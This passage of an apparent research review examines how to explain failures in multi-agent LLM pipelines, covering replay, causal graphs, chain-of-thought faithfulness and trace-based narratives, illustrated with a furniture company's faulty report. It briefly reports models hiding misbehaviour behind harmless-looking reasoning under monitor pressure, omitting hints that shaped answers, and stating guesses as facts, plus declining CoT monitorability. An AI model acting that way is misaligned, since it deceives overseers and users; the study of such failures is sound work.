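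The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read the same failed runs and mark the first mistake. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the 162 steps the models marked. Only seven marks were on the step with the largest fall. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A human software engineer did not do clearly better, since there was no fall at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers could test.

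Noise probably explains some of the cases where no fall appeared. Shen and colleagues typically compared 16 restarts before a marked step with 16 after it. With so few restarts, a real fall from 50 to 40 percent would not show up about a third of the time.

Shen and colleagues also use a different definition from Who&When. They compare each step with what the same agent would do on average. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its chance of success is already low before the step, so making the mistake doesn't lower it. Correcting that step could still rescue the run, so a model that marked it would be right by the Who&When definition, even though the measured chance did not change.

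The measurements are more clearly useful for deciding when to give up on a run and start again. Restarting at the point Shen and colleagues measured raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, whereas restarting where a model marked the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

Replay depends on restoring the original conditions, which is difficult. Shen and colleagues could restore them for only 70 of 94 runs and discarded the others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they often behaved differently from the original run. They differed from it for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it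 removed every difference.

Comparing one replay with another would not have revealed this problem, so an engineer needs to compare a replay with the original run. The problem's practical importance is less certain, because the final outcome did not change in any of the 24 states and the test involved no language model. Exact replay may be impossible for models rented from a provider, in which case the engineer would have to compare averages over many reruns.

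Replay can also be incomplete when an agent has changed something outside the conversation. Suppose the fetching model had saved June's figures in a shared file under the heading "September". Correcting only the model's message would leave the error in the file, and a later model might read it.

### Rebuilding a causal graph from the log

Graph methods avoid reruns by working out from the log which steps depended on which. Wang's AgentTrace links two steps if the same agent took them one after the other, if one agent sent the other a message, or if one step used data the other had produced. It then follows these links back from the step where the error appeared to collect every earlier step that leads to it.

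For the autumn report, the search would start at the sentence containing "comfortably" and go back through the writing and ratio models to the fetching model. All of them lead to the sentence, so the graph alone cannot identify the cause. AgentTrace therefore scores each candidate:

score = 0.70 P + 0.20 S + 0.05 C + 0.03 F + 0.02 K

P is based on the step's position, such as how early it came and how far it is from the visible error. S measures how well connected the step is, and C depends on whether words such as "error" and "maybe" appear. F reflects the agent's role and whether control had just passed from another agent, and K reflects how confident the text sounds.

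AgentTrace ranked the step that caused the failure first in 94.9 percent of 550 synthetic failures, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-4 reading the log. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run and GPT-4 took 8.3, so a company could use AgentTrace to analyse every failure.

AgentTrace's accuracy probably won't carry over to real pipelines. Each synthetic run had exactly one bug, and Wang's procedure put 60 percent of the bugs in the second or third step. Guessing from position alone was right 87.3 percent of the time. Wang argues that early decisions do shape everything that follows, which is plausible for runs that begin with a plan. But *Structural Baselines Matter* found that on the TRAIL traces, the best guess from position alone was right at most 10 percent of the time. Wang also reports that in 12 of AgentTrace's 28 misses, more than one step was a plausible root cause.

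Liao and colleagues have a language model build the graph, so that the graph reflects what the messages mean. The model traces the information behind the failure backwards, then forwards, noting where an error entered, changed form or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search contributes at most two suspect steps. The model then considers whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

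That last step resembles a replay, but the model only predicts how the repaired run would go. The method is also slower than a single reading of the log, and it can miss a failure that neither spread through messages nor formed a loop. Removing either part of the method lowered step accuracy in the program-assembled teams, from 50 to 33 percent without the search for loops and to 13 percent without the tracing of errors.

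A graph can include only recorded events. The pipeline's log doesn't include the accountants' decision to keep September's books open, so tracing back from the word "comfortably" ends at the query.

### Cause and responsibility

A model can take a step that causes a failure without being at fault. A step is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome. Responsibility also depends on what the model or person was supposed to do, and on whether they had the means to do it. For example, the writing model produced the false sentence about short-term debts, but "comfortably" was a fair description of the figure of 1.5 it had received.

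Chen and colleagues' definition combines the two, because it assigns a missed error to a verifier whose job was to catch it. An annotator applying it has to know every agent's role. A role can be misleading, as with the furniture company's checking model, which is supposed to check but does not have the accounts. Liao and colleagues' method uses rules to settle similar cases, such as whether a fault belongs to the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules are reasonable, but they are decisions about how to assign blame, and nobody can confirm that they are correct by checking a log.

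Many failures originate with people who don't appear in the trace. Design faults were the largest group in Cemri and colleagues' analysis, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites evidence that a badly specified plan can do more damage than no plan. Chen and colleagues found that correcting a step often didn't save a run because the system was badly designed. TraceElephant stores each system's design along with the trace, and including the design improves attribution. But the label still has to identify one component and one step, so it can't record that the developers should have given the checking model the accounts.

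Reruns can reveal a design fault of this kind. If the engineer restarts the pipeline twenty times before the accountants close September's books, the fetching model will retrieve June's figures every time. The chance of a correct report is zero from the start, so no step can lower it. Shen and colleagues call such tasks "doomed" and leave them out for this reason. In their experiment, the agent failed 28 of the 150 tasks on all eight attempts. Repeated failure is still useful to the engineer, because she then knows to check the instructions, the data and the design.

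She could then test the design with two reruns. In one, she puts the date 30 September in the query, so that the database returns nothing and the pipeline stops. In the other, she leaves the query unchanged, gives the checking model the accounts and tells it to compare dates. If each change alone keeps the false ratio out of the report, the company has two possible repairs. It still has to decide whether the person who worded the query or the person who approved the pipeline without a check against the ledger should have prevented the error.

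## Does the models' written reasoning explain the result?

The furniture company's engineer may also have the writing model's chain of thought, if the trace includes it. It might contain a passage such as "A ratio above 1 means the assets cover the debts. 1.5 leaves a good margin, so 'comfortably' is fair." This fully answers the finance director's question about the wording only if the model chose the word for that reason. Manuvinakurike and colleagues examined how useful such passages are in a working pipeline.

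### The Intel Labs study

Intel is building an assistant called MARIE to guide technicians through manual work in semiconductor plants. For the study, the researchers replaced this work with taking apart and assembling toy vehicles, such as cranes and dump trucks.

Some of the pipeline's steps are fixed, and planner agents choose the others. A lead planner always runs first and decides which other agents to call. For a question about the toy, a query planner chooses a database and decides whether to have the question reworded, and a retrieval agent finds and summarises passages from the toy's instructions. An answer planner then decides whether there is enough information to answer, and if not, another agent asks the technician for what is missing. Questions about the assistant itself go to a "chit-chat" agent that follows a set of policy rules. A safety agent compares every response with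 a policy document before the technician sees it.

The researchers prepared 281 questions, of which 129 were about the three toys (43 each), such as "How tight should the nuts be?" The other 152 came from interviews with manufacturing technicians about what they would want to ask at work, such as how the assistant protects their data. The technicians assumed that such assistants could do far more than they can.

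Each run of the pipeline used one of six small models for every agent. Three were ordinary models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion. The other three were DeepSeek versions of similar size, which DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's output to write out reasoning before answering.

Scorers rated each answer by how well it would serve an idealised technician.

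| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correct |
| 0.5 | Partly correct, or correct but mixed with unhelpful or confusing information |
| 0 | Incorrect |
| −1 | Dangerous or unsafe |

Three of the researchers scored a sample, and GPT-4o scored 2,529 items as an LLM judge (a model that scores other models' output). That number equals one answer per question from each of the six models, plus the reasoning behind each answer from the three DeepSeek models.

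The reasoning models' answers scored lower than the ordinary models' answers, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning quality was only weakly related to answer quality. Much of the reasoning scored 0.5 whether the answer was right or wrong.

The judge and the human scorers often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for the technicians' questions and 0.28 for the toy questions. If pₑ were 40 percent for both sets, the two would have agreed on about 69 percent of the technicians' questions and 57 percent of the toy questions. The judge was therefore less reliable on the toy questions, which are closer to the work Intel is building the assistant for. Random errors by a judge tend to hide a difference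 between models, so they probably don't explain the reasoning models' lower scores, but a consistent bias toward a certain style of answer could.

### "Explanations without explainability"

Manuvinakurike and colleagues conclude that chain of thought tends to produce "explanations without explainability". Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike summarize their study for a wider audience in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems*, which describes this as text that appears to explain a pipeline's inner workings but is wrong or misleading.

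The main example is the question "What is the dump box connected to?" On a toy dump truck, the dump box is the part that tips. The model's reasoning started with the toy's disassembly guide, then moved to what a dump box "typically" is, and described it as a component that holds clutch plates. According to the answer the technician received, the dump box was connected to the motor and the clutch system. The toy has no clutch, and the description would be wrong for a real truck too.

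The researchers suggest two possible explanations. One is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar approach gets in the way of the right one, so that the model wrote about machinery in general instead of using the toy's instructions. The other is that the retrieval agent supplied too little text, so the model relied on what it had learned in training. The published example contains the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the retrieved passages, which would help to decide between the two explanations. The reasoning mentions a guide with 152 steps but cites no step about the dump box, which is consistent with a retrieval failure but doesn't prove that one occurred.

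The reasoning helped the researchers by showing them where the answer went wrong. Looking for the cause still took considerably more work, which a technician at a workbench would not do.

The written reasoning in this example may be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, since the answer repeats the reasoning's mistake. The reasoning still fails the technician because it rests on a false belief about the toy and gives no sign of this. "Explanations without explainability" therefore covers accurate accounts that don't help the reader as well as inaccurate ones, and the two need different remedies.

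In another example, the system replied that it could communicate only in English, but when the researchers asked it in German where it lived, it answered sensibly in German. In its written reasoning, it had inferred "right now it's just English" from a context that listed only English. The researchers count a false premise, a hasty generalisation, and extra text for the user to read as three faults here. Readers can't examine the whole passage, because the paper's table of examples prints the reasoning for a question about privacy in its place. Even so, the quoted fragment would be useful to an engineer because it suggests that the model inferred its abilities from its instructions, in which case adding a list of languages might fix the error.

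The paper gives little attention to the privacy question, although it is the most interesting of the three. Asked how it protected data, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was not sure about the specifics, that "maybe there are layers of encryption", and that regular audits "might also be part of the process". Its answer then listed seven protective measures as facts. A technician who read only the answer would believe that the audits take place and would not know that the model had guessed. Here the written reasoning is the better guide to how far the answer can be trusted, which counts against the study's general conclusion.

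### Which of the study's claims hold

According to the paper's abstract, the reasoning does not improve end users' ability to understand the system or achieve their goals, but the study did not test this. Technicians supplied questions, but researchers and GPT-4o scored the answers on behalf of an imagined technician. Trials with people would be needed to learn how real users respond to visible reasoning.

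The claim that reasoning does not improve answers holds for these six models in this pipeline. The DeepSeek versions had extra training, which could have changed other abilities, such as following long instructions. A cleaner test would run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so the lower scores could also come from agents other than the one that wrote the answer. If the lead planner sends a toy question to the chit-chat agent, the answer will probably be poor, however well the chit-chat agent reasons. The researchers did not remove or replace single agents to test this, and they list it as future work.

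The DeepSeek versions date from early 2025 and the three ordinary models are older, so the claim does not extend to current reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has criticised such models in her research for relying on shortcuts, told the magazine that written reasoning "works" and "improves things", though she doubts whether the text matches what happens inside the model.

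The quality of the reasoning was only weakly related to the answers, so a technician using this system could not have judged an answer by how good its reasoning was. Part of the weakness may come from the scale, since scores that cluster at 0.5 vary too little to show a strong relation. The finding also doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning whether it reflected how the models reached their answers.

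Watkins and colleagues compare the handoffs in a pipeline to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. The comparison is plausible, but the study scored answers and reasoning, not what changed at each handoff. Its strongest evidence is the examples, which show that a pipeline can display fluent, detailed reasoning that leaves the reader no better informed about the toy, the language settings or the source of the error.

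### The case against chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue more broadly, in work updated in November 2026, that chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's answer, because experiments keep revealing causes that the text leaves out.

Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for the wrong option.

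Other researchers planted an answer in the prompt and counted how often models that used it acknowledged doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In a separate test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the specialised reasoning training. The training seems to help, but the result also depends a lot on the test, since DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39 percent in one and 59 percent in the other.

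Models also correct mistakes without saying so. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

In another example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. They found that it combined a remembered estimate for numbers of about that size with some actual addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as schools teach. This explanation came after the answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, but it is the kind of explanation a user would get by asking.

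Barez and colleagues consider some of these worse than others. They call the unmentioned hint actively misleading. After a silent correction, the answer is correct but the written account of it is partly wrong. Text that omits a shortcut is incomplete but not false.

They attribute the problem partly to how language models work. A model carries out many computations in parallel, but text is a single sequence. Asked for the square root of 144, it may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time. In one experiment, the model still answered 12 after the line "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its reasoning, so that line had little effect on the answer. They acknowledge that much of the evidence about these internal mechanisms comes from small models.

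Training can make written reasoning a less reliable explanation of what a model does. In an experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

To find out how often research relies on written reasoning, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. About 21.7 percent had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The overall figure depends on GPT-4o's reading of excerpts. People also checked the classifications in the high-stakes fields, but those fields contain too few papers for precise percentages.

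Two other studies question whether the content of the text matters to the model at all. *Beyond Semantics* trained some models on problems together with the steps of a standard search algorithm, and others on steps unrelated to the problem. The second group performed about as well. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models solving school mathematics often reached correct answers through invalid reasoning, and did so more often on harder problems.

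This last result seems to conflict with the view, discussed by Barez and colleagues, that written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard problems because models cannot solve them without it. Both can be true, because a model may depend on some of its steps while others are wrong or unnecessary. But a reader can't assume a step is valid just because the problem was hard.

### The reply: incomplete is not the same as unfaithful

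Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that much of this case rests on tests with planted hints, which count reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention it. They argue that any explanation in ordinary language has to compress what happened inside the model, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

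The researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The test classified at least 80 percent of the cases as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same reasoning.

In one test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the texts that had failed the hint test in many settings, and for 60 percent in one setting. In the other test, they altered the model so that it would forget a single reasoning step, then checked whether it answered differently without writing any reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The two tests often disagreed about which model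 was more faithful, which supports their point that no single test is sufficient.

Their most informative experiment measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the text:

Indirect effect = average of [ p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c) ]

x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, cₕ is the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, and p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The researchers showed the model x together with cₕ. If the hinted answer became more likely, cₕ had carried some of the hint's influence, even though it never mentioned the hint.

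With the professor hint, this happened for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning had some effect on the answers. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, it mostly affected the answer directly, and the reasoning contributed less.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention a hint if they had more attempts. They sampled many runs and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it:

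faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

In this formula, n is the number of runs in which the model adopted the hinted answer, c is now the number of those runs that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For the other hints, more attempts made little difference.

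The 0.9 doesn't show that any single explanation is likely to mention the hint. If 10 of 100 runs mention it, a random sample of 16 has an 84 percent chance of including at least one that does, but a reader who sees one explanation has only a 10 percent chance of learning about the hint. The measure rises with k whenever any run mentions the hint, so the rise alone can't show whether the model's other explanations are incomplete or misleading.

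The measurement is also flawed, because it relied on a language model to decide whether each text mentioned the hint. Only 36 percent of the texts it flagged did so, and it found only 31 percent of all the texts that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check does not cover the faithful@k figures, which depend on the same judge. Later experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model and a reasoning model gave broadly similar results, with differences between types of hint.

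Barez and colleagues answer the reply in one sentence, accepting that hint tests can overstate the problem but considering any notable degree of unfaithfulness a dangerous risk. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues require a text to mention only the critical causes, not every computation, and they want to keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chain of thought is faithful, and they too recommend combining it with other methods.

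Researchers still disagree about how to treat written reasoning that omits a cause that changed the answer. Suppose the furniture company's writing model had an instruction to "keep the tone reassuring", and that without it the model would have written "adequately" instead of "comfortably". Its written reasoning covers the ratio of 1.5 but not the instruction. Zaman and Srivastava could rightly point out that the sentences about the ratio may still have influenced the choice of word. But the finance director would not know about the instruction, the one fact that would make her change the word. The explanation would therefore fail for her purposes, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

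### When less of the reasoning is visible

The dispute is about reasoning that people can read, and they may be able to read less of it in future. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps.

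Models' ability to solve problems without written steps weakens one of the better arguments for trusting a chain of thought, which is that the steps must contain some of the work if the model can't solve the problem without them. When the model doesn't need the steps, the text may still describe how it reached its answer, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, which suggests that it will keep growing as models improve.

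Some researchers build models that use "latent" reasoning, in which the intermediate steps remain as numbers inside the model and never become text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much monitoring remains possible as reasoning moves out of the text.

Monitoring also works with less complete written reasoning than explanation requires. A monitor looking for signs of sabotage succeeds if a model writes one incriminating sentence. The finance director needs to know what caused a particular word, and the model may have left that out.

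Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its provider may not show it. OpenAI has kept its models' raw reasoning private since 2024, and according to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now do the same. OpenAI published the reasoning behind its solution to the mathematical problem as a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed what the companies offer developers. OpenAI returned a summary of the reasoning and a count of how much text the model had used. Anthropic offered summaries, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, left the reasoning out by default.

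Summarizing the reasoning can also remove information. If a summary of the writing model's reasoning doesn't include the instruction about tone, the engineer can't tell whether the full reasoning included it.

### Several models, each with its own reasoning

In a pipeline, the visible reasoning can be uneven. The furniture company might have the following arrangement.

| Model | Where it runs | Reasoning the engineer can read |
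|---|---|---|
| Fetching model | The company's own server | Full text |
| Ratio model | The company's own server | None, because it answers directly |
| Writing model | An outside provider | A summary |
| Checking model | Another outside provider | None, because the provider withholds it |

The finance director wants to know about the word "comfortably", but the model that fetched the data wrote the most detailed reasoning, and it had no part in choosing that word. An explanation assembled from whatever text is available would therefore cover the database query in the most detail and the approval in the least, and a reader could easily conclude that the query mattered most.

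A model can also leave useful doubts out of what it passes to the next model. Suppose the fetching model writes in its reasoning, "September may not be closed yet, so the latest closed quarter is probably June", and then passes on only the figures. Its reasoning is faithful and contains what the finance director needs, but the writing and checking models never receive it. Something similar happened within a single model in MARIE's privacy answer, which made guesses in its reasoning and then stated those guesses as facts in its reply. Another agent given that reply would have received the seven measures without the doubts.

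Passing all the reasoning along is also risky. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that if nothing checks an agent's reasoning against the available evidence, unfaithful reasoning can spread and end up in the agent's memory. A later model might then treat a guess as fact. The fetching model's remark about June is worth passing on only if the next model can recognize it as a guess and check the date.

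There is little direct evidence on whether reasoning in groups of agents is faithful. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reviews the earlier work on chain of thought and finds that it deals with single agents. *TriEx* (2026), an exception, had agents explain their decisions in games against each other, then compared the explanations with the agents' actions and with calculated values such as the odds of winning. In more complex games, more of the explanations were after-the-fact justifications. The comparison partly measures competence, though, because an agent that honestly misjudged the odds and acted on its mistake could also count as unfaithful.

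*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a simulated society carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers searched the free text for the last matching phrase or had the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag. A company that wants to compare what its agents decide with what they do should therefore ask for the tag.

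Hidden reasoning also limits which tests the engineer can run. She can replace the fetching model's reasoning with dots because that model runs on her own server, but she can't edit the reasoning of a writing model whose provider returns only a summary. She can still treat the summary as a hypothesis and test it by changing the writing model's input. If the summary attributes "comfortably" to the ratio, she can keep the ratio at 1.5 and run the model twenty times with the instruction about tone and twenty times without it. If the word mostly disappears without the instruction, the summary has left out a cause.

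## Can a reliable explanation be written from the record of a run?

A company can keep the execution trace of a run even when a provider hides its model's reasoning, but the trace may be very long. In a recent experiment, some traces, together with the instructions for reading them, came to more than 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The furniture company's finance director will not read a trace that long, and if she asks a language model to summarise it, the summary will be another fluent text that may not match the run.

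*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome, describes a method for summarizing a run from a checked report on its trace. A language model proposes the report's entries, a program rejects those that do not point to suitable evidence in the trace, and a language model writes a short narrative from the remaining entries.

### From the log to the narrative

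The method has six steps:

1. It converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations. Each observation is a user query, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection, an error or a final response. This keeps what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements small enough to assess one at a time.
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled, judging by its next action, and what evidence exists for each. Every proposal has to point to a place in the trace.
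4. A program discards pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check also asks whether the cited passage implies the requirement.
5. The program compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and labels each requirement.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the finished report, without going back to the log.

The labels depend on three variables, each 0 or 1. β is 1 if the agent acts as though the requirement is settled. εᵢₙₜ is 1 if something the agent wrote, such as a reflection or a tool input, supports the requirement. εₑₓₜ is 1 if something from outside the agent, such as a database row, supports it. A variable can be 1 only if it has at least one valid pointer.

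| β | εᵢₙₜ | εₑₓₜ | Label | Does behaviour match the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully Grounded | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self Grounded | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally Grounded | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine Gap | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed Internal Evidence | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed External Evidence | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed Recognition | No |

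A Genuine Gap counts as a match because the agent has no evidence and does not act as though it had any.

### One requirement from the quarterly report

For now, we can treat the furniture company's pipeline in the autumn run as a single agent. One requirement would be that the current assets and liabilities are those of 30 September. The database returned a row dated 30 June, and the agent's next action was to divide 48 by 32, so it treated the requirement as settled (β = 1). Neither the June row (εₑₓₜ = 0) nor the query for "the latest closed quarter" (εᵢₙₜ = 0) supports the requirement, so its label is Ungrounded. The narrative could then include a warning to the finance director that the pipeline calculated the ratio without evidence that the figures were from September.

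That is close to the warning she needs, but small changes in the earlier steps would remove it.

| What changes | β, εᵢₙₜ, εₑₓₜ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 0 | Ungrounded |
| The requirement mentions the figures but not the date | 1, 0, 1 | Externally Grounded |
| The model cites the June row as support, and the optional check is off | 1, 0, 1 | Externally Grounded |
| The agent writes "The latest closed quarter is September" before dividing | 1, 1, 0 | Self Grounded |

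The most worrying case is the agent writing a false sentence about September, because the agent then uses its own assertion as evidence. An auditor could still search for every Self Grounded label, and she should treat that label as a warning when it is attached to a fact such as a balance-sheet date.

The labels also do not distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. A row dated 30 June contradicts the requirement, but it gets the same 0 as an empty reply from the database. The narrator receives the observations along with the labels, so it could mention the June date, but it is not required to.

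### How faithful the reports were

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. They built a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and another that plans, acts and reflects in a loop. Each agent answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, the collection of traces with annotated errors, and covered the same GAIA questions.

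For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the trace and had it either fill in the whole report at once or explain the trace directly, with no report. Even with 20 attempts per trace, direct prompting produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, while the full method always produced one. Some of those failures occurred because the longest traces exceeded the limit of the researchers' free Gemini plan.

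A person built a reference report by hand for 32 of the traces. The researchers then scored fidelity as follows:

fidelity = requirements the report got right, summed over all steps ÷ requirements in the reference, summed over all steps

The full method scored 0.816 and the reports from direct prompting 0.061. Of the latter, 74 percent scored zero.

The scoring counted an entry as an error if even one label or pointer was wrong, which makes the gap look larger than it would to a reader. When the same narrator wrote from the reports that scored 0.061, people still found 87 percent of the narratives at least partly faithful to the trace. The main flaw in these narratives was missing content, and people considered only 48 percent of them complete.

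The full method's fidelity was 0.644 on the TRAIL traces, compared with 0.904 for the ReAct agent and 0.842 for the planning agent. Length can't explain the lower score, because all eight TRAIL traces had ten steps or fewer. The published traces mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't explicitly show its calls to outside tools, so there is less external evidence to cite. Chance may also play a part with so few traces, since the planning agent's short runs scored 0.794. Still, TRAIL is the only part of the test that used logs somebody else had produced, as a company would when applying the method to an existing pipeline.

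Human annotators preferred the full method's narratives to those from direct prompting. They compared the two on faithfulness, completeness, writing and overall quality for each of the 26 traces that had both. Of these 104 comparisons, the full method won 80, tied 23 and lost one. The paper gives no measure of agreement between annotators, which matters because experts who read agent logs often disagree about them.

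### What the model judge missed

The researchers also had a different language model, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, rate the narratives. The table compares its ratings with human ratings of the 86 narratives that both rated. Each cell gives the share of positive ratings, first from people and then from the model.

| Criterion | Full method (32) | Model-filled report, same narrator (31) | Direct prompting (23) |
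|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% / 97% | 87% / 48% | 48% / 26% |
| Complete | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
| Well written | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Good overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

The judge rated 83 percent of the directly prompted narratives positively overall, while people rated only 22 percent positively. Relying on the judge would have understated the full method's lead over direct prompting, which was 8 percentage points in the judge's ratings and 75 in people's. The judge also rated all 23 directly prompted narratives complete, but people rated seven of them incomplete.

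Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may give more weight to fluency and apparent completeness, and less to evidence from the trace. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with their faithfulness ratings (0.85). Some of that correlation may be a halo effect, in which a rater who dislikes a narrative marks it down on everything.

The judge did much better on faithfulness, for which it compared each narrative with the full method's structured report. It marked down 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace, but also 20 that people had accepted. Only one of those 20 narratives came from the full method. This is probably because the judge used the full method's own report as the standard, so a narrative written another way could lose marks for a true statement that the report didn't contain.

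The judge is therefore useful as a filter. A person who reread only the 34 narratives it rejected, instead of all 86, would find nearly all the bad ones. The judge is less suitable for comparing the full method with the alternatives.

### Evaluating explanations at scale

A bank that runs a pipeline for hundreds of clients can't have people rate every explanation, so it matters whether judges can replace them. Judges' reliability varies a lot with the task. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about images, a judge's scores for 250 answers had a correlation of 0.82 with human assessment. However, the people were rating how appropriate the judge's verdicts were, so they knew each verdict before giving their own view, which may have raised the agreement. Some of the disagreements arose because the judge was too lenient or matched keywords.

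*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports much weaker agreement for legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Three model judges correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. On comprehensiveness, the model judges agreed with one another (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect) far more than the human raters did (0.09). Adding model judges and checking that they agree would therefore have given false confidence. But the human average was noisy, so even a perfect judge could not have correlated strongly with it.

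One response is to measure a judge's errors and correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is:

π = (p − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here p is the share of narratives the judge approves, t is the share of good ones it approves, f is the share of bad ones it approves, and π is the estimated share that are really good. Taking people's overall ratings as the truth, the 86 narratives give t = 0.887 and f = 0.667. Applied to the directly prompted narratives, the formula gives:

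(0.826 − 0.667) ÷ (0.887 − 0.667) ≈ 0.72

The corrected estimate is that 72 percent of the directly prompted narratives are good, but people approved only 22 percent. The correction fails because the judge's errors are not spread evenly. The judge approved four of the five narratives in this group that people liked and 15 of the 18 they disliked. Its approval therefore carried almost no information about these texts, and no formula can recover that information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows for error rates that differ between groups, but this helps only where the judge has some ability to tell good from bad.

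*BiasTrace* (2026), which studies the reasoning behind biased answers, was more cautious. It compared a judge with human annotators on each label and dropped two labels for which agreement (Cohen's kappa) stayed below 0.3. By that rule, the judge of the trace narratives could keep rating faithfulness against a checked report (0.63) but not completeness (0.28). It could also keep rating overall quality (0.41), even though it was wrong about most of the directly prompted narratives. A company should therefore also have people rate a sample from each method it compares.

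High ratings, even from people, do not show that an explanation helps anyone. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) treat usefulness as separate from quality. Earlier work had found that language models can turn the output of explanation methods into texts that score highly on plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. They ran five experiments on energy forecasting to test whether such texts are also useful in practice. Vineis and colleagues asked people to rate narratives, but did not test whether the narratives helped readers make better decisions. For the finance director, a better test would be whether she holds back a report with a wrong date more often than a correct one.

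### Where the method stops

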